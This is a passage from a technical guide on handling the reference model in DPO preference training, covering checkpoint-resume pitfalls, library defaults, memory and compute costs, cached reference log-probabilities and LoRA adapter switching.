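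For the example pair, at beta 0.1, the possible cases look like this:

| Case | Policy margin at start | Reference margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First launch | −20 | −20 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Resumed, checkpoint passed to `train()` | −12 | −20 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Resumed, checkpoint passed as `model` | −12 | −12 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Second stage, no reference named | −12 | −12 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
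| Second stage, SFT model passed as `ref_model` | −12 | −20 | 0.371 | 0.31 |

Resuming with the half-trained checkpoint as the reference, instead of the SFT model, raises the reference margin by 8 and the optimal policy margin by the same amount. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen completion, the optimal policy margin rises from −9 to −1. The policy can then drift further from the SFT model than the chosen beta was meant to allow. On a cluster that interrupts jobs every few hours, the reference changes again at each restart, so the final model depends on when the interruptions came.

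The bug often comes from a launch script that looks for the latest checkpoint and, if it finds one, uses that path as the model path. This is convenient for SFT, where no second model depends on the path, although it loses the optimizer state. For DPO, the model path should stay the same across restarts, and only the resume path should change.

A second training stage is different because replacing the reference may be what you want. Suppose stage one trained on general preferences and stage two trains on safety preferences. By default, stage two keeps the policy close to the stage-one model, which protects what the policy learned in stage one. If you pass the SFT model as `ref_model` instead, beta limits the total distance from the SFT model over both stages. Pairs that resemble those of stage one then start with smaller gradient weights, because stage one has already shifted the policy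 toward their chosen responses. Either choice can be reasonable, but the code handles a deliberate second stage and a botched restart the same way, so their rows in the table are identical.

If you load a finished DPO model into a new trainer for evaluation without naming a reference, the trainer compares the model with itself, so the implicit rewards are all zero and the loss is 0.693. In an evaluation-only run without a named reference, the KTO script from LlamaFactory (2025) also uses the policy as its own reference, but it then deletes the reward metrics from the results. Naming the SFT checkpoint as the reference gives meaningful rewards.

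### Defaults in the other libraries

When it trains, LlamaFactory's script follows the same pattern as TRL. It builds the reference model from the launch settings and passes the resume checkpoint separately to `train()`, so a restart that keeps the original model setting also keeps the original reference.

NVIDIA's NeMo RL finds the latest checkpoint automatically. On a restart, it loads the policy's weights and optimizer state from that checkpoint, while a separate flag makes it set up a reference model. The user never has to edit the model path, which removes the most likely source of the error.

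OpenRLHF also keeps the paths separate. OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing* describes `--ckpt.path` and `--ckpt.load_enable` for resuming, and the saved state includes the position in the dataset, so the run doesn't repeat pairs. If the directory holds no valid checkpoint, OpenRLHF starts training from scratch. A loss that jumps back to 0.693 after a restart can therefore mean either that the reference now has the policy's trained weights or that the policy is back to the SFT model's weights. The policy's log-probabilities distinguish the two cases. For the example pair, they would be −118 and −106 in the first case and −120 and −100 in the second.

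OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists `--ref.model_name_or_path`, which replaces the older `--ref_pretrain`, as the option for the reference model. It gives no default, so your version's DPO script is the place to check for one.

AReaL's *Alignment with HHRLHF Dataset* describes two explicit settings, `actor.path` for the policy and `ref.path` for the reference, and recommends the SFT checkpoint for both. Explicit paths prevent an accidental default, but someone who changes `actor.path` to a new SFT model and forgets `ref.path` will still be using the old model as the reference. AReaL's demonstration run uses the base version of Qwen2.5 7B as both the initial policy and the reference, and its loss starts near 0.693, as it should. The share of pairs with correctly ordered implicit rewards rises from 0.50 to about 0.70 in one epoch.

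*Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* uses two paths for the policy. `model.name_or_path` points to the configuration and vocabulary, and `model.load_from` points to the weights that training starts from. In its example, the first is the original Llama 3 8B and the second is the SFT checkpoint, so a reference built from the first path would be the base model. The README doesn't specify which path the reference uses, but a first loss of 0.693 would rule out the base model. In an older version, described in ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the configuration of each loss also sets `use_reference_model`, so anyone who adds a loss has to set it correctly.

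According to Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Open-instruct's script scores the dataset with the reference model, stores the results and removes the model from memory before training begins. The model path still matters because, as camilablank explains, the name of the stored file is a hash of the dataset, the base model's identifier and several settings. If you relaunch with a half-trained checkpoint as the model, the hash changes, and the script would compute new values from the wrong weights.

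The safest approach with torchtune's full-weight recipe, as with HALOs, is to read the checkpoint paths in the configuration and then check that the first loss has the expected value.

### What a live reference costs

An 8-billion-parameter reference in bf16 takes 16 GB, at two bytes per parameter. The policy needs far more, because training also stores gradients and optimizer state. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter:

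| Stored for the policy | Bytes per parameter | Memory at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in bf16 | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients in bf16 | 2 | 16 GB |
| Float32 copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two averages in float32 | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The reference model raises the total by one eighth, from 128 to 144 GB. These totals exclude activations and the models' outputs. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* points out that the policy pass and the reference pass each build a tensor with one value for every combination of token and vocabulary entry. For Llama 3, which has about 128,000 vocabulary entries, each tensor takes 2.1 GB in float32 for a pair of 2,048-token sequences.

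NeMo RL can avoid it by computing the log-probabilities in chunks of 256 tokens and discarding each chunk's output, which reduces the tensor to about 0.13 GB per sequence. NVIDIA says the resulting loss values are numerically equivalent. The option works for both models, but not with context parallelism, which splits long sequences across GPUs.

The proportional increase in compute is larger. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass about 4. For a model with $N$ parameters, ordinary training takes $6N$ operations per token, and the reference's forward pass adds $2N$, or one third more. Many runs use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding the policy's activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. TRL turns it on by default. With full recomputation, the policy takes $8N$ operations per token, so the reference raises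 the total by one quarter, to $10N$.

Running the reference model alongside training often takes little compute in absolute terms. UltraFeedback has 64,000 pairs, so if each of the two sequences in a pair is 500 tokens long, prompt included, one epoch has 64 million tokens. An 8-billion-parameter reference model needs about $10^{18}$ operations to score them. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second does this in 43 minutes, compared with 2.8 hours for the policy with full recomputation.

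Liu and colleagues paired policies of 7 billion parameters with a reference of 70 billion. Keeping that reference loaded during training takes 140 GB in bf16, more than the 112 GB for the policy's entire training state. The reference also needs 140 billion operations per token, compared with the policy's 56 billion. Storing its log-probabilities beforehand is therefore the obvious choice if you train for more than one epoch.

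### Sharding and offloading

Without sharding, each GPU holds a full copy of both the policy and the reference model. In *Running DPOTrainer with custom gpu management*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user with four 80 GB GPUs counts eight models for a plain multi-GPU launch. This wastes memory with the thread's half-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter policy wouldn't fit at all.

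Sharding splits the stored data across GPUs. DeepSpeed, a library for distributed training, offers it in stages under the name ZeRO. Stage 1 splits the optimizer state, stage 2 also splits the gradients, and stage 3 also splits the weights. PyTorch's FSDP can split all three as well. A frozen reference has no gradients or optimizer state, so stages 1 and 2 do nothing for it. On eight GPUs, with an 8-billion-parameter policy and reference, the memory per GPU before activations is:

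| Setup | Policy | Reference | Total per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharding | 128 GB | 16 GB | 144 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 30 GB | 16 GB | 46 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2, 8-bit reference | 30 GB | about 8 GB | about 38 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3, or FSDP with everything split | 16 GB | 2 GB | 18 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3, reference offloaded to CPU | 16 GB | 0 GB between passes | 16 GB |

The reference accounts for more than a third of the memory in the table at stage 2 and a ninth at stage 3. Stage 3 only reduces the reference's memory if the code shards it too, which means passing it to DeepSpeed or FSDP separately from the policy. TRL has a helper for this, `prepare_deepspeed`, which Hugging Face's KTO trainer imports alongside the function that creates the reference. It is easy to forget this step in a custom training loop and leave a full 16 GB copy on every GPU.

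The example DPO command in OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* uses ZeRO stage 3 with bf16, and HALOs trains with FSDP by default. PyTorch gives a torchtune command for full-weight DPO of Llama 3.1 8B on four GPUs. Splitting 144 GB evenly over four GPUs puts 36 GB on each, which fits on an 80 GB card with room for activations.

When weights are sharded, each GPU has to collect the missing parts of a layer from the other GPUs before running it. The reference model's forward pass adds another round of this communication for the whole model. Larger micro-batches reduce the amount of communication per token.

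Offloading moves the reference to the CPU's memory between forward passes, which OpenRLHF does with `--ref.offload`. This lowers peak GPU memory use because the peak usually comes during the policy's backward pass, when the reference is idle. However, the reference has to be copied back to the GPU before its next forward pass. Over a link that sustains 25 GB per second, loading 16 GB takes 0.64 seconds. At the speed assumed above, training the policy on one pair of 2,048-token sequences takes about 0.66 seconds, so loading the whole reference for each pair would nearly double the step time. If the reference is sharded over eight GPUs, each one loads only 2 GB, which takes 0.08 seconds. Offloading therefore works best with sharding, but it then saves only 2 GB per GPU, so it is worth trying only when a run slightly exceeds the available memory.

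### Float32, bf16 and 8-bit references

A TRL default can double the memory the reference model takes. If you pass the model by name, Hugging Face loads it in float32 unless you specify another format. The policy still needs 16 bytes per parameter, now split into 4 for the weights, 4 for the gradients and 8 for Adam. But a float32 reference takes 32 GB instead of 16, unless DeepSpeed converts it.

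The documented way to change the weights' format is to set `model_init_kwargs={"dtype": torch.bfloat16}`. Full-weight training in bf16 can stall, though, unless there is a float32 copy of the weights elsewhere. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, while an Adam step at TRL's default learning rate of $10^{-6}$ moves a weight by roughly 0.000001, so rounding leaves the weight unchanged. DeepSpeed's bf16 mode avoids this by keeping a float32 copy, but a plain PyTorch optimizer doesn't keep one.

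It is safer to leave the policy in float32 and convert only the reference. Older versions of TRL had a separate setting for this, `ref_model_init_kwargs`, but the current configuration no longer lists it, so you have to load the reference yourself:

```
reference = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("sft-model", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
trainer   = DPOTrainer(model="sft-model", ref_model=reference,
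                       args=args, train_dataset=data)
```

You can also end up with two formats by accident. Since version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, `from_pretrained` takes the format from the model's configuration, and that format is often bf16. If you then pass the policy by name and the reference as a loaded object, you get a float32 policy and a bf16 reference. If the SFT checkpoint was saved in bf16, both models hold the same weights, and their outputs differ only because of rounding during the forward pass. If it was saved in float32, converting it to bf16 changes individual weights by up to 0.4%. In both cases the first loss should be very close to 0.693, and a clear difference from that value points to another problem.

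Loading the reference model in 8-bit reduces memory use further. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to load it with `load_in_8bit=True` and pass it as `ref_model`, which brings an 8-billion-parameter reference down to about 8 GB. The policy is not quantized, but rounding the reference's weights changes that model slightly, and the resulting errors directly affect the offset that the loss subtracts.

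If rounding lowers the reference's log-probabilities by 0.01 per token on average, the example pair's log-probabilities fall from −120 to −121.5 for the chosen completion (150 tokens) and from −100 to −101 for the rejected one (100 tokens). The reference margin moves from −20 to −20.5. At beta 0.1, an untrained policy then has a scaled margin of 0.05 instead of 0, and the gradient weight is 0.49 instead of 0.50. The effect is small but depends on length. Pairs with a longer chosen completion start with slightly less weight, and pairs with a longer rejected completion start with slightly more. A length-normalised loss cancels an error that is the same for every token.

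Errors that vary from token to token partly cancel. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the reference margin of the example pair is off by about 0.8, or 0.08 after scaling. Unlike dropout noise, this error is the same in every epoch, so more training doesn't remove it, and the optimal policy margin shifts by the full 0.8.

Both error sizes are made up, and Hugging Face gives no measurement with its code. You can measure the error by scoring a few hundred pairs with both the bf16 and the 8-bit reference, subtracting the two reference margins for each pair, and multiplying by beta. If most of the results are below 0.1 in size, the gradient weights for those pairs are off by at most about 0.025 at the start of training. You can't get this kind of mixed setup through OpenRLHF's shared loading flags, because `--ds.load_in_4bit` applies to every model in the run.

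For most full-weight runs, an 8-bit reference isn't worth the extra error. Sharding over eight GPUs already reduces the bf16 reference to 2 GB per GPU, and 8-bit weights would save only 1 GB more on each. An 8-bit reference makes more sense when the code can't shard the reference, or when the reference is much larger than the policy. Storing a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits reduces it from 140 GB to about 70 GB.

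## Computing reference log-probabilities before training

A frozen reference model always gives the same two log-probabilities for a preference pair, so you can compute them once, store them and train without the reference model. Open-instruct's DPO script always does this, and HALOs and TRL offer it as an option. Fireworks AI, a cloud platform for training and serving models, also caches reference log-probabilities in its DPO recipe.

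### The procedure

A stored value belongs to one exact sequence of tokens, so the tokenizer, chat template, truncation and mask must be final before the reference model runs. This sketch reuses `completion_logps` from the live setup:

```
# 1. Fix the data: template, tokens, truncation and masks are final after this
train, evaluation = prepare(train_pairs), prepare(eval_pairs)

# 2. Score both sets once
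reference = load(sft_path).eval()             # eval() turns dropout off
store = {}
with torch.no_grad():
    for batch in batches(train + evaluation, size=32):
        chosen   = completion_logps(reference, batch.chosen_ids, batch.chosen_mask)
        rejected = completion_logps(reference, batch.rejected_ids, batch.rejected_mask)
        for key, c, r in zip(batch.keys, chosen.tolist(), rejected.tolist()):
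            store[key] = (c, r)               # two numbers per pair
torch.save(store, "reference_logps.pt")

# 3. Free the reference model
del reference
torch.cuda.empty_cache()

# 4. Train, looking up the stored values by key
policy = load(sft_path)
for batch in shuffled(train):
    ref_chosen, ref_rejected = lookup(store, batch.keys)
    ...                                       # policy pass and loss as before
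```

The safest key is a hash of the pair's token IDs and masks. If someone later changes the template, the hashes change too, and the lookup stops with an error instead of returning log-probabilities computed for different text.

Row numbers are simpler, and example code from Fireworks AI uses them. They are safe while the cache and dataset stay in the same process, but fragile once you save the cache to a file. Fireworks' recipes skip pairs with a side that is too long. If you number the pairs after such a filter and later lower the length limit, every pair after the first newly dropped one gets another pair's values. If the reference margins have a standard deviation of 20 across the dataset, using values from the wrong pairs raises the average initial loss at beta 0.1 from 0.693 to about 1.3.

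Scoring on several GPUs can also break the order. PyTorch's distributed sampler assigns rows to the GPUs in turn and, by default, repeats a few so that every GPU gets the same number. With 64,003 pairs on eight GPUs, you get back 64,008 values in a different order from the dataset. This is harmless if each value is stored with its pair's key. Otherwise, the code has to restore the order and drop the five duplicates before it attaches the values, and you can shuffle the dataset only after that.

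The evaluation set also needs stored reference log-probabilities. Otherwise, the reference model has to be in memory for every evaluation during training. EasyDeL uses separate flags to track whether it has already scored the training set and the evaluation set.

The scoring pass stores no activations for a backward pass, so it can use larger batches than training. For example, a user who can train on at most 8 examples per batch could score 32 at a time. In TRL, `precompute_ref_batch_size` sets the scoring batch size, which defaults to the training batch size.

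Deleting the reference model frees its memory only if nothing else points to the model. A trainer object or distributed wrapper that still holds the model keeps its weights on the GPU, so it helps to check the allocated memory before loading the policy.

### Storage and compute

Storing two 4-byte values per pair takes about 0.5 MB for 64,000 pairs. The file is this small because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that occur in each completion. A full next-token distribution has one value for every vocabulary entry. With a vocabulary of 128,000, storing these distributions in bf16 would take 256 MB for one 1,000-token completion and about 33 TB for both completions of all 64,000 pairs.

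You can also store one log-probability per token. At 1,000 tokens per completion, this takes about 0.5 GB for the whole dataset. Storing per-token values lets you switch between a summed and a length-normalised loss, or remove the end-of-sequence token from the mask, without running the reference model again.

The compute saving depends on how often you reuse the values. With $N$ parameters in the policy and a reference of the same size, training takes $6N$ operations per token and scoring takes $2N$. A live reference scores the data in every epoch, and a precomputed one scores it once:

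| Run | Live reference | Precomputed reference | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 8N | 8N | none |
| Three epochs | 24N | 20N | 17% |
| Three epochs, full gradient checkpointing | 30N | 26N | 13% |
| Five one-epoch runs with different betas | 40N | 32N | 20% |
| Three epochs, full gradient checkpointing, reference ten times as large | 84N | 44N | 48% |

TRL's defaults of three epochs and gradient checkpointing correspond to the 13% row. For 64 million tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, caching reduces the total from 10.7 GPU-hours to 9.2, at the GPU speed assumed for the live reference. The final recipe of *Tulu 3* trains for one epoch, so caching saves no compute there. Caching helps with a beta sweep because the stored values don't depend on beta or the learning rate. The last row corresponds to the 7-billion-parameter policy and 70-billion-parameter reference that Liu and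 colleagues tested together.

The memory saving doesn't depend on the number of epochs. In the eight-GPU setup of the previous section, removing the reference saves 16 GB per GPU under ZeRO stage 2 and 2 GB under stage 3, plus the output tensor of its forward pass. For a single one-epoch run with a sharded reference, saving 2 GB may not be worth the extra code. Precomputing is better for repeated runs, several epochs, or a large or unsharded reference.

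Scoring the dataset first delays the start of training. Ai2 warns open-instruct users that they won't see training losses until the scoring is done. The cache that camilablank published covers 259,922 pairs and uses a 7-billion-parameter reference. If each sequence has 1,000 tokens, scoring those pairs takes about 5 GPU-hours at the same speed, or 38 minutes on eight GPUs. A mistake in the training loop shows up only after that wait, but running the whole script on a few hundred pairs first can reveal it sooner.

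### What makes stored values invalid

Stored values become wrong when the policy no longer sees the tokens that the reference scored, or when you meant to use a different reference. Fireworks AI tells users to keep the base model, the tokenizer and the rendering consistent with the cache, where rendering means turning the messages into text. The common cases are:

| Change after caching | What goes wrong |
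|---|---|
| Chat template | The reference scored the completion after a different prompt, or with different end markers |
| Truncation length or side | The stored sum covers tokens that the policy doesn't see, or omits tokens that it does |
| Completion mask | One sum includes tokens, such as the end-of-sequence token, that the other leaves out |
| Tokenizer | The same text becomes different tokens, so the stored values may not match what the policy scores |
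| Starting checkpoint | The values are still correct for the old model, but the policy no longer starts from its reference |
| Augmentation during training | The altered text has no stored value |
| Completions generated during training | New completions have no stored value |

Truncating completions differently in the reference pass and the training run can cause a large error. Suppose the reference scores the example pair in full, but a shorter limit in the training run cuts the chosen completion from 150 to 100 tokens. At −0.8 per token, an untrained policy gives the shortened completion −80, while the stored reference value is still −120. The policy margin is now +20 and the reference margin is −20, so the scaled margin at beta 0.1 is 4. The loss and the gradient weight are both 0.018. The pair therefore contributes very little to training, and its implicit reward looks excellent before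 the policy has trained on it.

A library upgrade can cause the same problem. Hugging Face now supports only `keep_start` as TRL's truncation mode and plans to remove `keep_end` in version 2.0. `keep_end` cuts off the beginning of the prompt, while `keep_start` cuts off the end of the completion. After a switch to `keep_start`, reference log-probabilities computed with `keep_end` are wrong for every sequence that exceeds the length limit.

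Templates are easy to overlook because they come with the tokenizer. With reasoning models, the template may also determine whether reasoning from earlier turns stays in the conversation, which Fireworks AI says depends on the base model. A template change can then alter the prompt, and with it the completion's log-probability, even if the completion's tokens stay the same, so the hash key should cover both the prompt and the completion.

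DPO's stored reference log-probabilities stay valid if you change beta, the learning rate, the number of epochs or the shuffling. They also stay valid if you switch from DPO to IPO, which uses the same two values for each pair. If you correct a label by swapping the chosen and rejected completions, you also need to swap their stored values. To add new pairs to the cache, you only need to score those pairs.

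For completions sampled from the policy during training, you can work in rounds, each time generating a batch of pairs, scoring it with the reference model, and training on it. You need the reference model only briefly in each round. If you update the reference model during a run, you can't use a one-time cache.

### What KTO needs stored

KTO also uses mismatched pairs, which combine a prompt with a completion from another example in the batch. Its cache therefore stores two reference log-probabilities per example, one for the example's own completion and one for the mismatched completion, both given the example's prompt. With 4-byte values, the cache for 128,000 examples takes about 1 MB.

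The mismatched value is correct only while the pairing stays the same. Suppose the code pairs each prompt with the next completion in its batch, and the last prompt with the first completion. In a batch of four, prompt 4 gets completion 1. If you raise the batch size to eight, prompt 4 gets completion 5, but the cache still holds the value for completion 1. Unlike a DPO cache, a KTO cache is therefore valid only for the batch size and data order used to compute it.

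TRL keeps the pairing stable by requiring sequential sampling for any KTO loss that estimates the KL divergence. According to Hugging Face, the KTO trainer's `apo_zero_unpaired` loss doesn't use this estimate, so it needs only the completion's own reference log-probability.

The README of *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* contains a toy version of KTO that averages the log-ratios of the batch's own chosen and rejected completions. According to the README, this differs from the proper loss. The toy version uses no mismatched prompt-completion pairs, so it can't test whether a cache holds the reference log-probabilities that real KTO needs for those pairs.

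### Numerical differences between the two passes

With a live reference that scores the same batch with the same code, the policy and reference make the same rounding errors at the first step, and the errors cancel. A scoring pass that ran earlier may round differently, for several reasons:

- **Batch size and padding.** In exact arithmetic, the other sequences in a batch and the padding have no effect. On a GPU, the size of the batch can change which routine multiplies the matrices and in what order it adds the products, and so the last digits of the result.
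- **Attention kernel.** Different implementations of attention add the same terms in different orders. TRL's `padding_free` option joins all the sequences in a batch into one and needs FlashAttention 2 or 3, so it uses a different code path from padded batches.
- **Precision.** One pass may run in bf16 and the other in float32.
- **Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its subnetworks. When two of these have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change the choice, and the token's log-probability can jump.

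Scoring the data with a separate inference engine adds to the first three. A post on Hugging Face's site, *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl*, deals with this problem in reinforcement learning, where the inference server vLLM generates text in bf16 while the trainer may use another precision.

For the size of the effect, there is a figure from another reinforcement learning library. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* gives a KL divergence of about $3\times10^{-5}$ as the unavoidable difference between the attention kernels of vLLM and PyTorch. Suppose this is an average per token and carries over to DPO. For small differences, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio, so the standard deviation per token is

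$$\sqrt{2 \times 3\times10^{-5}} \approx 0.0077$$

If the errors are independent, they grow with the square root of the number of tokens:

| Pair and loss | Beta | Error in the scaled margin | Shift in the initial gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example pair (250 tokens), summed | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Example pair, summed | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Two completions of 2,000 tokens, summed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
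| Two completions of 2,000 tokens, summed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Example pair, length-normalised | 5 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

At the usual beta of 0.1, the numerical error from precomputing the reference log-probabilities is too small to matter. With long completions and a beta of 1.0, it is large enough to change how the loss weights individual pairs, so the scoring pass should then use the same precision and attention kernel as training. A live reference doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because once the policy's weights change, its rounding errors no longer match the reference's.

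The error could be larger for mixture-of-experts models. With made-up numbers, if 1% of tokens switch experts and each switch moves the log-probability by 0.3 in a random direction, the example pair's margin is off by about 0.5, or 0.05 after scaling by a beta of 0.1. You can measure the error by scoring a few hundred pairs twice with different batch sizes.

There is little direct evidence on whether computing reference log-probabilities before training changes the trained model. *Tulu 3* reports nearly identical training losses from a test on Llama 3.1 that combined caching with separate forward passes for the chosen and rejected completions. That is good evidence against a large numerical error, but the comparison doesn't cover benchmark scores, so the claim that the finished models are equivalent rests on the mathematics and this one comparison of losses. A small difference would also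 be hard to detect. When Ai2 reran its 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO recipe, the new model was roughly on par with the original but differed slightly on some benchmarks, and Ai2 warns that random seeds alone can change the results.

### Caching in HALOs and open-instruct

The two libraries store the same kind of values but differ in how they decide whether an old file is still valid.

| | HALOs | open-instruct |
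|---|---|---|
| When it caches | If you set `cache_reference_logprobs=true` | Always, in `dpo_tune_cache.py` |
| File | Pickle file | PyTorch file with one float32 array each for chosen and rejected completions |
| How a later run reuses it | You pass the file's path in place of the reference model | The script looks for a file whose name matches the run's settings |
| Who checks that it fits | You | The script, through a hash of the settings |

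HALOs suits a series of runs when you know the data and the reference model haven't changed. Its README lists the reuse option as `++reference model=PATH`, which a shell would split into two arguments at the space, so you'll need to look up the exact name in the configuration.

open-instruct's hash covers the dataset, the model, the preprocessing, the loss type, whether the script processes both completions in one forward pass, and whether the run uses LoRA. If any of these differ, the script ignores the cached file. To use someone else's file, such as the one camilablank published, you place it in a directory and set `REFERENCE_LOGPROBS_CACHE_PATH` to that directory.

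Including the loss type in the hash prevents a summed loss from using a cache built for a length-normalised loss, which may hold per-token averages. For the example pair, these averages are −0.8 and −1.0, which would give a reference margin of +0.2 instead of −20. An untrained policy would then start this pair with a loss of 2.14 and a gradient weight of 0.88.

The script can score the data again unnecessarily. Turning on LoRA, for example, changes the hash and therefore the file name, even though the frozen SFT model is the same. The script can also reuse outdated values, because the hash includes the model's identifier rather than its weights. If you overwrite a checkpoint in a local directory and keep the path, the hash may stay the same, and the run would use log-probabilities from the old weights. Giving every checkpoint its own path avoids this.

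Neither project gives a general figure for the memory saved. According to the HALOs README, caching will "substantially reduce memory". *Tulu 3* shows lower peak memory on eight H100 GPUs, but its comparison combines caching with separate forward passes, which halve the number of sequences the model processes at once. The size of the reference model's share on each GPU is a better estimate of the memory saved by caching alone.

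### TRL's restrictions

In TRL, `precompute_ref_log_probs=True` turns on precomputing. Hugging Face rules out three combinations for DPO:

- **Streaming datasets.** TRL doesn't support the option with an `IterableDataset` for training or evaluation. A streaming dataset delivers examples one after another and may have no known length, so the trainer can't score all of it beforehand and attach the results. If the data fits on disk, load it as an ordinary dataset.
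- **The Liger kernel.** Liger is a set of GPU routines that save memory, by 60% according to Hugging Face. Its DPO loss probably computes the reference log-probabilities within the same routine as the policy's, which would leave no place for stored values.
- **Reference syncing.** With `sync_ref_model=True`, the reference changes during the run.

The KTO trainer has the same three restrictions and also rejects precomputing for vision datasets. The DPO trainer's list doesn't mention vision data.

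Precomputing can't be combined with Liger, so if the goal is to save memory, the choice depends on which saves more. Precomputing saves 16 GB per GPU with an unsharded 8-billion-parameter reference. With the reference sharded over eight GPUs, it saves only 2 GB of weights per GPU, while the policy's output tensor alone takes 2.1 GB for a pair of 2,048-token sequences and grows with the batch. Liger is then likely to save more, especially with long sequences.

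### Documented caching bugs

This feature had two bugs during the period covered by *trl metrics*, a dataset of comments from TRL's issue tracker. In December 2024, users found that the stored values never reached the loss. Hugging Face's trainer removes dataset columns that aren't on a list of expected names, and the DPO trainer's list omitted `ref_chosen_logps` and `ref_rejected_logps`. The fix was to add both names. Setting `remove_unused_columns=False` also worked.

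If the columns are missing, the trainer's behavior depends on its code. It may run the reference model again, which only wastes time. If it has already freed the reference model and uses the policy instead, the policy and reference margins are equal at every step, so the logged loss stays at 0.693 and every gradient weight stays at 0.5. Training still changes the model, but without the shrinking weight that Rafailov and colleagues considered essential. A project that pins a TRL version from that period may still have the bug.

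A thread from March 2025 reports a crash in a PyTorch lookup that fails when its inputs are on different devices. A user got around it for stages 1 and 2, which appear to be DeepSpeed's, by loading the reference model explicitly instead of leaving it to the trainer. The crash probably happened because the trainer tried to score the data with a policy that DeepSpeed hadn't yet moved to the GPU. The user saw the explicitly loaded model disappear from the GPU once the scoring was done, so it doesn't take up GPU memory for the whole run.

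verl-omni documents a precision bug in reinforcement learning that a DPO cache could easily reproduce. Its scheduler stored intermediate results in bf16, and the trainer later recomputed log-probabilities from them in float32. The ratio between new and old probabilities was then consistently below 1 at the first step, when it should have been close to 1. The cause was the storage format, so the remedy is to keep those results in float32. In a DPO cache, the damage would be greater than the usual rounding noise. With bf16's spacing of 0.5 near −120, each stored log-probability could be off by up to 0.25, and the reference margin by up to 0.5. Float32 avoids this at a cost of 4 extra bytes per pair.

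## Setting the reference when training adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each weight matrix you select. One of the two starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins. Switching the adapter off later restores the original model, so a DPO run can use the same frozen weights for both models, with the adapter on for the policy and off for the reference.

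This saves proportionally more memory than dropping the second model would in full-weight training. On Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter of rank 16 (the inner dimension of the two matrices) on every linear layer has about 42 million weights, or 0.5% of the model. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, TRL's guide to adapter training, puts the usual share at 0.1% to 1%. At 16 bytes per trainable weight, the adapter takes 0.7 GB, next to 16 GB for the frozen weights in bf16. A separate reference would nearly double that total, whereas in full-weight training it adds an eighth. (Loading the frozen weights in bf16 is safe here, because no optimizer step has to register in them.)

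The switch doesn't save any compute, because the reference still needs a forward pass of $2N$ operations per token. With adapters, the policy needs only about $4N$, because the backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights. The reference therefore adds about half to the policy's compute, compared with a third in full-weight training, so precomputing becomes worthwhile sooner.

### One training step with the switch

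The training loop from the live setup needs only one model:

```
for ids, mask in loader:
    with torch.no_grad(), disable_adapter(model):
        ref_logps = completion_logps(model, ids, mask)   # adapter off
    policy_logps = completion_logps(model, ids, mask)    # adapter on again
    loss = dpo_loss(policy_logps, ref_logps, beta)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
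```

According to PyTorch's *disable_adapter* page, torchtune's `disable_adapter` finds every module in the network that has a callable `adapter_params` attribute and a `disabled` attribute. It sets `disabled` to true on each one, runs the code in the `with` block, and then sets it back to false. A custom adapter layer that lacks either attribute would stay active, so the reference log-probabilities would include part of the policy's training and change at every step.

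TRL does the same with its own context manager, which Hugging Face described in the version 0.7.10 documentation as handling a "null reference model".

The adapter must be on again before `loss.backward()`. With gradient checkpointing, the recomputed forward pass uses whatever adapter is active at that moment.

Switching the adapter off also doesn't undo changes to the base model, so if a run trains the model's own bias terms along with the adapter, the trained biases stay in place. Hugging Face's examples avoid this with `bias="none"`. They also set `lora_dropout` to 0.05, which is harmless at the first step for a new adapter because its output is zero. With an adapter that has already gone through SFT, dropout adds noise to the policy's log-probabilities from the start, so it's best to make sure the adapter's dropout is off too.

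### When switching off gives the wrong model

Many projects also train the SFT stage with LoRA, so the SFT model is the pretrained base plus an adapter. If DPO continues training that same adapter, switching it off to compute the reference also removes the SFT updates. The reference is then the pretrained base model, while the policy starts from the SFT model.

In the earlier example, SFT raised the margin of the example pair from −35 to −20. The policy margin starts at −20 in both rows, and beta is 0.1:

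| Reference | Reference margin | Initial gradient weight | Optimal policy margin if 75% of raters prefer the chosen completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −20 | 0.50 | −9 |
| Pretrained base model | −35 | 0.18 | −24 |

Data that reflect the raters' 75% would move the policy margin from −20 up to −9 with the right reference, but down to −24 with the base model as reference. In the second case, DPO would leave this pair ranked worse than SFT did. Pairs where SFT happened to favour the rejected completion instead start with a weight above 0.5. The initial weights therefore depend on how SFT changed each pair's margin, which has little to do with what the raters preferred.

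Beta also now scales the penalty for distance from a model that was never trained to answer instructions, and no term in DPO holds the policy near the SFT model. In runs that apply DPO directly to a base model, by contrast, the policy and reference at least start out identical. Nothing crashes, but the first logged loss will usually differ from 0.693.

### Three remedies

Hugging Face's documentation for TRL 0.7.10 lists three ways to set up the reference model when the SFT model was trained with LoRA. The memory figures below are for an 8-billion-parameter model in bf16 and the rank-16 adapter described above, stored in float32.

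| Remedy | Extra memory for the reference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Load two full instances, each with the SFT adapter | 16 GB | Memory |
| Merge the SFT adapter into the base and add a new adapter | None | Possible loss of quality in the merge |
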